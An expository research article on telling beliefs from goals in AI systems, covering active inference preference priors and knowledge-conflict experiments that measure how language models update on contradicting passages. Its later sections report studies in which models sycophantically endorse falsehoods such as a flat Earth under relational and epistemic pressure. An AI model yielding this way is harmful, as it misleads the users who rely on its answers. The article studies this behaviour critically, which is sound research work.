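The separation between beliefs and preferences is easy to miss because Friston and others often call preferences "prior beliefs", and a 2022 textbook describes the approach as replacing value with belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that its direction of fit depends on how the system uses it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, write in *Active Inference* that the framework explicitly preserves the distinction. In their description, an agent can represent that it is in one state while desiring an outcome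 it has not yet reached.

How preferences themselves should change is less settled. Sajid and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn which outcomes it can achieve and adopt those as its preferences. Junker and colleagues criticise a later model of this kind, in which the agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. They compare it to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices he has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and eats it happily for the rest of his life. In the model's own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its target learned to seek out the obstacles.

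This rule is an odd account of taste, but it resembles what Sen found among women who had stopped wanting the health care they didn't expect to get. It also affects testing, because repeated evidence would change a real goal. If a server room stayed at 30 degrees for long enough, an agent with this rule would come to prefer 30.

### What the choice of preferences changes

Preferences can affect what an agent comes to believe even when they are kept separate from its beliefs. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this with simulated agents on a nine-square grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. Of the 256 possible plans of four moves, only six led to the goal.

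Torresan and colleagues varied the preference distribution in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, whereas a soft one spreads it, with more on squares nearer the target. They also gave some agents a separate preference for each time step, which marks out a route of intermediate goals. They call this goal shaping. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

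All agents with hard preferences and goal shaping reached the target in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with soft preferences and goal shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally in later episodes. Without goal shaping, the success rate collapsed around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 percent of agents reaching the target in most later episodes. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones.

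The preferences also changed what the agents learned. Those with goal shaping kept to one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, while those without it eventually found all six routes. An agent with a strong, detailed goal can therefore have worse beliefs about the world because it never explored the rest of it. The agents had no record of their own actions and had to infer from their observations which plan they had followed. Agents with goal shaping consistently settled on the same plan, while no single plan stood out for the others.

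Part of the trouble without goal shaping came from the risk term, which can favour plans that the agent knows little about. Suppose the preference prior gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. A plan certain to reach the target has a risk of about 0.08, and a plan certain to end on a wrong square has a risk of about 4.6. A plan whose destination is completely unknown, with a probability of one ninth for every square, has a risk of only about 1.9. An agent that has not yet learned a reliable route may therefore choose an unfamiliar plan over one that it knows to fail, and it can also overrate a plan merely because it is unfamiliar. Anyone watching the agent choose such a plan could easily conclude that it did not have the goal, although its preferences had not changed.

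### What each version predicts for a counterevidence test

The server room now has four possible occupants, all of which start from 20 degrees and receive a reading of 30:

| What the system has | Estimate after the reading | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| A weak belief and no goal | 29.9 | off |
| A firm belief and no goal | 20.1 | off |
| An optimistic prior | 20.1 | on |
| A preference prior for 20, with a weak belief | 29.9 | on |

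A test that records only the estimate would group the optimistic prior with the firm belief, and the preference prior with the weak belief. Each group would contain one system with a goal and one without.

If a network stored its goals as optimistic priors, it would make sense to look for resistance to updating, but researchers would still need another way to rule out firm beliefs. The resistance should also continue when the system can't act. If its fans were unplugged, a system with an optimistic prior would keep predicting 20 degrees despite the continuing error.

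If a network had preference priors instead, it would readily accept that the room is at 30, so a search for resistant claims about the present would miss its goals. It might still resist changing its forecasts, because they depend on what it expects to do. In the example with *β* = 1, it gives a 90 percent chance to a reading of 20 after its chosen plan has run. Telling it that the room is at 30 now would not change that forecast. Telling it that the fans are broken would, though neither would change its preference for 20.

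Experimenters should therefore separate questions about how things are from questions about how they will turn out. A favourable forecast that depends on the system's own actions isn't conclusive evidence of a goal either, since an onlooker who knows about the fans could make the same forecast. A system could also overestimate its chances of a good outcome without doing anything to bring it about. Researchers can measure this kind of optimistically biased belief in language models, but it is not an optimistic prior.

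### Whether a model's predictions fulfil themselves

Language models also make predictions, and in a limited sense those predictions come true because the models make them. A model that gives "Jassy" a high probability will usually produce "Jassy". This looks a little like a hand moving because the brain predicted it would.

The resemblance is limited. An error signal keeps the hand moving when it falls short of the mug, but when the model picks an unlikely token, the basic procedure has no step that compares the token with the prediction and corrects it. The model's prediction is also about the text, so producing the name "Jassy" only makes it true that the name is in the text. To fulfill an optimistic prior that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, the model would have to act on the company.

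A preference prior would be hard to identify in a language model. Wilson and colleagues want to use active inference to assess agency in AI systems of any design, but their worked example is a small simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, whose preferences the researchers specified and can look up. They contrast this with networks trained end to end, in which nobody has labelled which numbers represent beliefs and which represent preferences. To apply the distinction to a language model, researchers would first have to find out which of its internal states, if any, score possible actions and which only estimate facts.

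## How experiments measure whether a model updates

Most counterevidence tests leave a model's internal states alone and work only with its answers. The usual design is a knowledge-conflict experiment, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any supporting text. Its reply is the closed-book answer.
2. Write or find a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with the passage in the prompt.
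4. Compare the two answers.

This looks simple, but choices at each step can change the result.

At the first step, a single reply might be a guess, or the model might only be agreeing with the wording of the question. Chatbots tend to endorse whatever view the user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore counted a claim as part of a model's knowledge only if the model gave the same answer to several paraphrases of the question and rejected the opposite answer.

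As a different check, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for an answer and the background information behind it, then gave the model its own text as a passage and repeated the question. Most answers stayed the same, but Vicuna-33B changed 16.6 percent of its answers on one set of questions after reading its own text. The researchers dropped such cases, so their results apply to facts that a model recalls firmly.

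It also matters whether the second question comes in a new conversation, because a model may be less likely to change an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation.

### From swapped names to real documents

The second step has changed the most. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues made their passages by swapping names. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that relied on the passage would answer "Taiwan".

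Researchers tested versions of T5, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning it to answer questions from a passage. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, went back to the original answer instead of using the one in the passage in up to 20 percent of cases. A model fine-tuned on questions about news articles did so in up to 75 percent. Larger models relied more on memory.

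These figures may overstate how much language models resist updating, because swapping a name in a passage can leave other details that support the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT was given "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument" and still named Washington, D.C. as the capital. A careful human reader would probably also suspect an error.

The way Longpre and colleagues selected questions was also a problem. They kept questions that the model had answered correctly when given the original passage, so it could have taken some of those answers from the passage without having them stored in its weights. On questions whose answers had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the model rarely went back to the original answer, perhaps because it had never memorized it.

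The number of passages also mattered. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) used a system trained to read several passages at once. When its search component reliably found passages containing the answer, the system seldom answered from memory. Among the cases where it gave either the original or the substituted answer, it gave the original in less than 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on a set of trivia questions.

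Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write each contradicting passage from scratch. If a model had named Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT would invent evidence that Jeff Dean held the job. A separate model checked that each passage supported the contradicting answer. The eight models tested were highly receptive to these passages when given only one, though they often resisted passages made by swapping names.

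When the prompt also contained a passage supporting the original answer, the models tended to keep that answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased reasoner could do the same. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of Warsaw as Poland's capital, and a good passage multiplies the odds by 20 in favour of whatever it claims. A passage for London alone changes the odds to 9 to 20, so London becomes the better answer. Adding an equally good, independent passage for Warsaw returns the odds to 9 to 1. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that the model gives the contradicting passage less weight than it deserves.

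In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used real documents instead of invented evidence. They collected questions that a model got wrong from memory, then gave it a document with the right answer. In one example, the model's answer from memory is that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the document says it was cholera. Across six sets of questions, the three models in their main results kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases.

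The drop from 75 percent to 6 percent or less may not be due to the real documents. The later experiment also used newer models, started from wrong answers (which a model may hold less confidently), and used prompts chosen for accuracy with the documents. Any of these differences could have made the models more likely to change their answers.

Kortukov and colleagues also examined the few cases in which a model did not update. In these cases, the document often contained the model's wrong answer. For example, a model answered from memory that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and it repeated this after reading that Coldplay headlined the show with Beyoncé as a guest. The researchers call this effect parametric bias. They tested it by adding the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B then kept 12.5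 percent of its wrong answers, up from 1.4 percent without the added text.

That increase is not a response to evidence, since a name labelled as unrelated doesn't support any answer. Repetition may partly explain it, because naming any candidate in a prompt can make the model more likely to produce that name. A fair comparison would therefore also insert a wrong name that the model had not originally given.

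### Counting answers

Once researchers have both answers, they need a score. Longpre and colleagues introduced the memorization ratio:

*M*<sub>R</sub> = *p*<sub>o</sub> / (*p*<sub>o</sub> + *p*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the fraction of cases in which the model gives the original answer after reading the passage, and *p*<sub>s</sub> is the fraction in which it gives the substitute answer. If a model answers 100 questions with 20 original answers, 40 substitutes and 40 other replies, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 40), or about 33 percent.

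The ratio leaves out the other 40 replies. A model that gave 2 original answers, 4 substitutes and 94 other replies would also score 33 percent, although it would mostly be confused. In practice, the ratio can leave out a large share of answers. On average, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6 percent of the cases that Kortukov and colleagues tested, changed to the right answer in 77.0 percent, and changed to a different wrong answer, which the document didn't support, in 21.3 percent. Its ratio would be about 2 percent, and would leave out that last group.

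Longpre and colleagues read a sample of 40 such replies to passages with swapped names. Almost half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage, but about a fifth only reworded the original or the substituted answer. They also replaced names with synonyms, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These passages contradicted nothing, yet the model still gave some third answer at least 15 percent of the time, so some answers change just because the text has changed.

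The ratio also counts an unchanged answer as no update. On questions from the fine-tuning data, when T5 kept its original answer despite a swapped name, it was less confident than before in 63 percent of cases. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a belief that has moved halfway towards the evidence from a goal that hasn't moved at all, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for representations that resist evidence.

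### Measuring probabilities

Probabilities can reveal these smaller changes. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues propose two scores. The persuasion score measures how much a particular context *c* shifts the model's answers to a question *q*:

*ψ*(*c*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln(*P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *P*(*a* | *q*))

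The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. *P*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of an answer when the prompt contains the context, and *P*(*a* | *q*) is its average probability over all the contexts considered. The score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference also uses to compare predicted and preferred outcomes. It is measured in nats, and a score of zero means the context makes no difference.

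The susceptibility score measures how easily contexts in general shift the answers to a question. It is the average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

*χ*(*q*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) × *ψ*(*c*, *q*)

Suppose there are only two contexts, each equally likely, and only two possible answers. After a passage supporting Warsaw, a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. After a passage supporting London, it gives each of them 0.5. The averages are then 0.7 for Warsaw and 0.3 for London, and the scores are:

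- Warsaw passage: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 nats
- London passage: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats
- Susceptibility: (0.116 + 0.087) / 2 ≈ 0.102 nats

The passage that confirms the model's answer is the more "persuasive" of the two. The score measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a high score can't show that a model yielded to counterevidence.

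Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with questions on 122 topics. Half the people, places and other things in the questions were real and half were invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the real ones had significantly lower susceptibility on 73 topics when the questions were open-ended and on 61 when they called for a yes or no. This is the expected result if stored knowledge makes a model harder to sway.

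The model's actual answers gave weaker support for the persuasion scores. Contexts that got the model to adopt their answer scored significantly higher than those that didn't on only 59 percent of topics for open questions and 34 percent for yes-or-no questions. The scores also depend on which contexts the researchers include. Because computing the probability of every possible answer would take too long, the researchers used only the probabilities for the next token, which can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

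Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add a direction. Their targeted persuasion score measures how much closer a context brings the model's answers to a chosen target distribution *σ*:

*ρ* = *W*(*P*(· | *q*), *σ*) − *W*(*P*(· | *c*, *q*), *σ*)

*P*(· | *q*) is now the distribution of answers with no context. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the simplest version, all wrong answers are equally far from a single target answer, and the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model gives London a probability of 0.2 without a passage, the London passage in the example scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the Warsaw passage scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

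Researchers can also account for how close each answer is to the target. Suppose a model is certain that a film deserves 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, and a glowing review makes it certain of 7. With 9 as the target, the simple version of the score is 0 because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. If distance is the gap between two ratings divided by 9, the score is the drop in distance from the target, which is 6/9 − 2/9, or about 0.44.

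In a test with 500 questions about official languages, Nguyen and colleagues found that some contexts made the contradicting answer much more likely without making it the model's top choice. They also found that contradictory information had more influence at the beginning or end of a long context than in the middle, an effect that counting top answers did not reveal.

A score that tracks only the answer a passage supports can miss a loss of confidence in the original answer. If a passage supporting London lowers the probability of Warsaw from 0.8 to 0.4, but the lost probability goes to Kraków, the score is zero. To measure whether a model gives up a claim, researchers should report both how far the probability of the original answer falls and how far the probability of the contradicting answer rises.

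### Revising a claim or reporting a document

Even a perfect score would show only that the answer changed, not why. A model that now answers "London" may have revised its claim about Poland, but it may also be taking the question to be about the passage or giving in to the user. Only revising the claim is the kind of updating that direction of fit is about.

Many knowledge-conflict experiments resemble a reading test, because the instructions tell the model to use the passage. A child tested on a passage about a town on the Moon will give the population stated in the text, but nobody would conclude that she believes people live there. One prompt from Kortukov and colleagues asks for an answer "by extracting information directly from the context". If a model then changes its answer from "malaria" to "cholera", it has followed the prompt, and its stored claim about Tesla may be unchanged.

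Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task. Depending on the task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both its own answer and the one in the passage. They also varied how believable the contradiction was. For example, if a model's stored answer was that a boulder had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the cause was Mars's gravity in the plausible passage and a dance party in the implausible one.

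The contradictions hardly affected copying but lowered performance on all the tasks that needed knowledge. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the accuracy on questions it had to answer only from memory was:

| Passage in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's stored answer | 89.2 |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7 |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8 |

If the model had changed its answers only because it took the questions to be about the passage, telling it to use only memory should have restored the original answers. This mostly worked when the passages were implausible, but not when they were plausible. Stronger or weaker instructions raised or lowered overall accuracy, but the pattern remained. So the model can't have been merely reporting the document in every answer it changed.

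The results don't prove that GPT-5.2 updated its beliefs either. The model had to say what it would have answered without the passage, not what is true, and a person who had just changed her mind could still do that. GPT-5.2's errors may therefore show only that it can't keep the passage from affecting its answer, much as the names labelled "Unrelated text" affected the models in the earlier experiment. Accuracy was higher with implausible passages, though, which suggests some sensitivity to the quality of the evidence.

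The same models also failed in the opposite direction. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. These additional errors are failures to read the passage correctly or follow instructions, not refusals to revise a belief, because the task only asked the model to report what the passage said. A count of unchanged answers would misclassify them as update resistance.

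### Giving in to the speaker

A chatbot can change its answer without receiving any evidence, just as people sometimes agree with a claim to end an argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to talk models out of five well-established claims. They opened by falsely stating that the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, or 2 + 2 = 5, then argued with the model after it rejected the statement.

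Their method, which they call an adversarial dialogue tree, is a branching script in which the next challenge depends on the model's last reply. It uses four kinds of challenge:

- **Epistemic** challenges attack the model's claim to know anything, for instance by pointing out that it only repeats patterns in its training data.
- **Relational** challenges appeal to friendship or trust and ask the model to prove its loyalty by agreeing.
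- **Concession exploitation** takes a small admission that the model has made and demands that it apply the same standard to the claim in dispute.
- **Meta-argumentative** challenges criticise the way the model argues, for example by accusing it of always finding a graceful way to avoid committing itself.

None of these is evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. If a model cannot check its training data, that applies equally to every fact it has learned, so it is no more reason to doubt that the Earth is round than that Paris is in France.

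Sokol and colleagues counted a dialogue as a capitulation if the model endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment on the true one. Admitting uncertainty alone did not count, nor did an answer the model presented as hypothetical. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim.

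All sixteen models eventually gave in. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough to sway all of them. When asked to take a risk and be vulnerable, a DeepSeek model replied that it was putting its training data down and that the Earth is flat. Some of the newer models rejected this kind of pressure and explained what was wrong with the argument. They gave in only after long exchanges about the limits of their knowledge and their style of arguing.

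The researchers conclude that the models did not protect these claims the way people supposedly protect their most basic beliefs. If the claims had been central to a model's picture of the world, the model should have kept them and given up whatever conflicted with them, even when it couldn't answer an objection. Jim would treat 2 + 2 = 4 this way, staying sure of it no matter how things appeared.

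This conclusion needs several qualifications, most of which appear in the paper itself. A model counted as capitulating if it did so in any one of its five conversations, so the results don't show how often it happened. The study also combined endorsing a falsehood with suspending judgment, which are quite different responses. It didn't test ordinary facts in the same dialogues, so a basic claim may still have been harder to dislodge than a trivial one. It also didn't test people, who might also have said strange things by the end.

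The scripts also make it hard to separate changing a claim from following an order. One of the relational prompts tells the model to state plainly that the true claim is false and to add no caveats, so a model that does this may only be following the instruction. The researchers told the models not to agree only hypothetically, but they accept that a model might still have been playing along without saying so. They suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives in.

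According to the paper's methods section, the researchers stopped when a model capitulated, but according to the caption of its main chart, every dialogue continued for 20 turns. Any turns after capitulation would help to interpret the results, because a model that went back to saying the Earth is round as soon as the pressure eased had probably never revised the claim.

The capitulations show that a model can reverse its answer without any evidence against it. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that a stored claim responds to evidence, even when the change follows a contradicting message. Resistance to this kind of pressure is equally poor evidence of a goal, because a belief shouldn't change in response to a demand for loyalty, and the newer models' greater resistance might reflect better reasoning or training against sycophancy.

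### One claim in nineteen phrasings

Pressure can also come from a single sentence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel et al., 2026) tested whether the phrasing of that sentence affects a model's answer. The researchers took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a false one, and phrased each false claim in 19 ways. The user might state outright that London is the capital of France, attribute the claim to an authority, present it as hearsay, or explain it in baby talk.

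Afterwards the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the model as following the user only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. This guards against models that tend to give the same answer regardless of the question. They also left out any fact that a model got wrong before it saw the false claim, and excluded two of the 18 models because they got too few of the facts right.

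The context-following rate is the number of answers that follow the user divided by the number that follow either the user or the original fact. It equals one minus the memorization ratio and, like that ratio, excludes all other replies.

Averaged over the 16 remaining models, baby talk, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals were more persuasive than average. Counterfactuals, reports of what someone else believes, hesitant statements and questions were less persuasive than average.

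Part of this pattern makes sense as a response to evidence. An encyclopedia is a better source than somebody's brother, and a speaker who says that London "might" be the capital gives less reason to believe it than one who is sure. But baby talk, swearing and commands to remember something add no evidence.

Suppositions can change a model's answers, even though "Suppose London is the capital of France" doesn't claim that it is. A model that then says London is the capital has probably answered within the supposition, and it would be a mistake to count this as belief revision. Some of the answers that follow a flat assertion are probably ambiguous in the same way.

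Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the user less than smaller ones did, while the fine-tuned Qwen models often followed the user at every size. Fine-tuning to follow instructions usually made models less compliant with false claims, but it made the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters 18 percentage points more compliant. Two models may therefore differ in update resistance because of how their developers trained them to treat users, rather than how they store a particular fact.

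### What to hold fixed

To measure updating, an experiment has to isolate the effect of the evidence. It should compare the model's answers after a contradicting passage with its answers after a control passage that gives no reason to doubt the original claim. The two passages should match in length, tone, the rival answer they name, and how much they seem to invite the model to agree. If the control prompt has no passage at all, any of these other differences could account for a change in the model's answer.

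For the question about Poland, the contradicting passage might cite an official notice that the parliament has moved the capital to London. The matching passage could mention London just as often, in the same official style, but describe a trade agreement. Suppose the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.90 with no passage, 0.75 with the matching passage and 0.40 with the contradicting passage. The contradicting passage lowers the probability by 0.50, but the matching passage lowers it by 0.15 without providing any relevant evidence, so the best estimate of the update is 0.35.

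For this subtraction to work, several features must stay the same in both prompts:

- **The question and its answer options**, including whether the model has to answer yes or no.
- **The instruction** about whether to use the passage, memory or both. The most useful question is what is true given everything the model has read.
- **The mentions of each answer**, since a name can affect the result even under the label "Unrelated text".
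- **The position and length of the passage**, because evidence in the middle of a long text has less effect.
- **The speaker, the tone and the amount of pressure**, so that a model that is eager to please has no more reason to agree in one condition than in the other.

Researchers should also vary the quality of the evidence while keeping everything else the same. If a government notice changes the model's answer more than a rumour does, and both change it more than the trade agreement does, it would be hard to attribute the change to sycophancy or copying.

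A few extra questions can then help to identify the reason for a changed answer. In clear cases, one would expect the following:

| Why the model answered "London" | Asked what is actually true | Asked the usual question after a passage labelled as fiction | Asked after a user insists but gives no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It revised its claim | London | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| It was reporting the passage | Warsaw | London | Warsaw |
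| It gave in to the speaker | London | Warsaw | London |

Real models won't fit the rows neatly, since a model that accepts good evidence may also give in to pressure. Asking about the consequences of a revised claim can provide a further check. A model that has revised its claim about the capital should also change its answer about where foreign embassies to Poland would normally be, even if the passage never mentions embassies. This check isn't decisive, because after GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it also described horizons and sunsets consistent with that claim. The check is most informative if the model applies the consequences to a new task without a reminder of the passage or the person who supplied it.

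Matching the prompts does not make two claims comparable. If a model gives up a false belief about Tesla more readily than its belief about the location of Poland's capital, the difference may come entirely from how confident it was in each belief beforehand, even if the passages presenting the counterevidence are equally good.

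## Why confident factual memories also resist

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to Warsaw being Poland's capital and 0.10 to London. It then reads a passage that is four times as likely to appear if the capital is London than if it is Warsaw. By Bayes' rule, the odds for Warsaw should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 0.69. If the model had started at 0.999, the same passage should move the odds from 999:1 to 999:4, a probability of about 0.996.

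Both models have updated correctly on the passage, even though one probability drops by 21 percentage points and the other by only 0.3. In both cases, the passage subtracts ln 4, or 1.386, from the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The more confident model starts with higher log-odds, so it needs more evidence to change its answer. Two independent passages of this strength would make London the more probable answer for the model that started at 0.90, while the model that started at 0.999 would need five.

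A belief can survive counterevidence simply because it was well supported to begin with, just as a firm prediction that a server room is cool can outweigh one warm reading. A model's parametric confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer before it sees any counterevidence. Researchers who don't account for this confidence could mistake any well-known fact for a goal.

### How much resistance is too much

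Residual resistance is the amount by which a model's shift falls short of the shift that the evidence warrants:

*R* = ln *B* − (*ℓ*<sub>0</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> are the log-odds of the original answer before and after the passage. *B*, the strength of the passage, is how many times more likely the passage is to appear if the rival answer is true than if the original is. *R* is zero for an ideal reasoner, positive for a model that updates too little, and negative for one that updates too much.

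If a 4-to-1 passage lowers a model's probability for Warsaw from 0.90 to 0.85, the log-odds fall by 0.463, so *R* is 1.386 − 0.463, or 0.923. If the same passage lowers another model's probability from 0.999 to 0.996, *R* is almost zero. The first model therefore resisted too much, even though its probability fell further.

*B* is usually unknown, though it is easy to calculate for a source with a track record. If a database is right four times out of five and only two answers are possible, its answer is 4-to-1 evidence. But the bare sentence "The capital of Poland is London" has no identified source. In ordinary text it is more likely to be a joke, a slip or an exam question than a report that the capital has changed, so a model that ignored it might have no residual resistance.

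The strength of a passage as evidence also depends on what else the model knows. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make false sentences, such as "The capital of Poland is Beijing." The more often a city appeared in the Pythia models' training text, the less often the models accepted it as another country's capital. For example, they were more likely to accept Palikir than Beijing. This may be because a model that knows Beijing well also knows that it is the capital of China, which is evidence that it isn't the capital of Poland.

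Researchers also can't work out *B* from the model's reaction, because models react to things that aren't evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave the Pythia models a false sentence about a capital twice instead of once, models of every size chose the false answer 85 to 97 percent of the time, although a second copy adds no information. The wording of the question could matter even more. Qwen3-14B never favoured the correct capital in a question-and-answer format, but favoured it 95 percent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". A paragraph of unrelated biology between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent in one Pythia model and lowered it by 39 points in a Ministral model.

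Experimenters can get around some of this by comparing claims with each other. If the passages against claims *a* and *b* are equally strong, ln *B* cancels out:

*R*<sub>a</sub> − *R*<sub>b</sub> = (shift in *b*) − (shift in *a*)

Suppose counterevidence passages lower the log-odds of a hundred claims by about 1.4 each, but lower those of one other claim by only 0.4. That claim has an extra resistance of about 1.0, regardless of how strong the passages are. But this comparison assumes that the passages are equally strong, and the Beijing example shows that using the same sentence template doesn't guarantee this.

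### How closely resistance follows confidence

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured parametric confidence directly. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from documents about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, then changed the answer in each document by varying amounts. They changed numbers to between a tenth and ten times their original value and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names with similar, fictitious or absurd ones, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

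Wu and colleagues tested six models, three of which gave access to token probabilities. Those three were less likely to give up an answer when they were more confident in it, on all six subjects. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the share of answers that followed the document by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model.

This slope is gentler than one might expect. If every document favored its answer by 4 to 1 and only two answers were possible, an ideal reasoner would follow the document only when its confidence in its own answer was below 0.80. Real documents vary in strength, which would make the change more gradual. Even so, the shallowest slope implies that a model with complete confidence follows the document only about 10 percentage points less often than a model with almost none. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o and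 GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong answer more than 60 percent of the time, and the other four models did so 31 to 53 percent of the time.

The confidence figures are also inflated. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.68, but it answered 47 percent of the questions correctly without a document. Llama-3 averaged 0.73 and got 23 percent right. Part of the gap may come from averaging over the tokens in an answer. If three tokens each have a probability of 0.9, their average is 0.9, but the whole answer has a probability of only 0.73. Anyone who put these averages into Bayes' rule would expect more resistance than the models' accuracy justifies.

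GPT-4o's token probabilities still helped identify the correct answer. For each question, Wu and colleagues compared its answers with and without the document and kept the one with the higher probability. This raised accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent, and comparing percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities raised it to 75.4 percent. On these questions, then, GPT-4o's main failing was resisting the document too little.

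The size of the change in the document mattered too. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched when the document gave 30 mg (the right answer) or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. A pharmacist would also distrust a document that recommended 300 mg, so GPT-4o's resistance looks like a response to weaker evidence.

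### The same sentence after the model has answered

In the May 2026 preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, genres and writers of creative works. He sorted the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Pages in the least-viewed group had 27 to 373 views, and those in the most-viewed group had 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, he wrote one sentence stating a false answer of the right type, such as another director's name.

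In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the question and the model's own answer to it. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent:

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After answering, obscure | After answering, well known |
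|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the false sentence stood alone, nearly every model accepted it, and how well known the fact was made a clear difference only for Llama. Once the models had given their own answers, all of them were less likely to adopt the false answer when the fact was well known, although the effect in Gemini was too small to be reliable. In a regression on the individual questions, the odds of adopting the false answer fell by 31 to 40 percent for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views.

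A model's earlier answer adds no evidence about who directed a film, because it came from the same weights the model would use to answer again. An ideal reasoner would therefore respond to the false sentence the same way in both conditions. The models didn't, so they updated by the wrong amount in at least one condition. Perhaps they treated the lone sentence as a reading exercise and noticed a dispute only in the conversation. They may also tend to stay consistent with text they have already produced. Neither explanation involves wanting a particular person to have directed the film.

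GPT-5.5 resisted much less when the message containing the false sentence also told it what it had said earlier. It then adopted 98.2 percent of the false answers, compared with 84.0 percent when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. But that conversation also contained the words "New source disagrees", so commitment to the earlier answer may not explain the whole difference.

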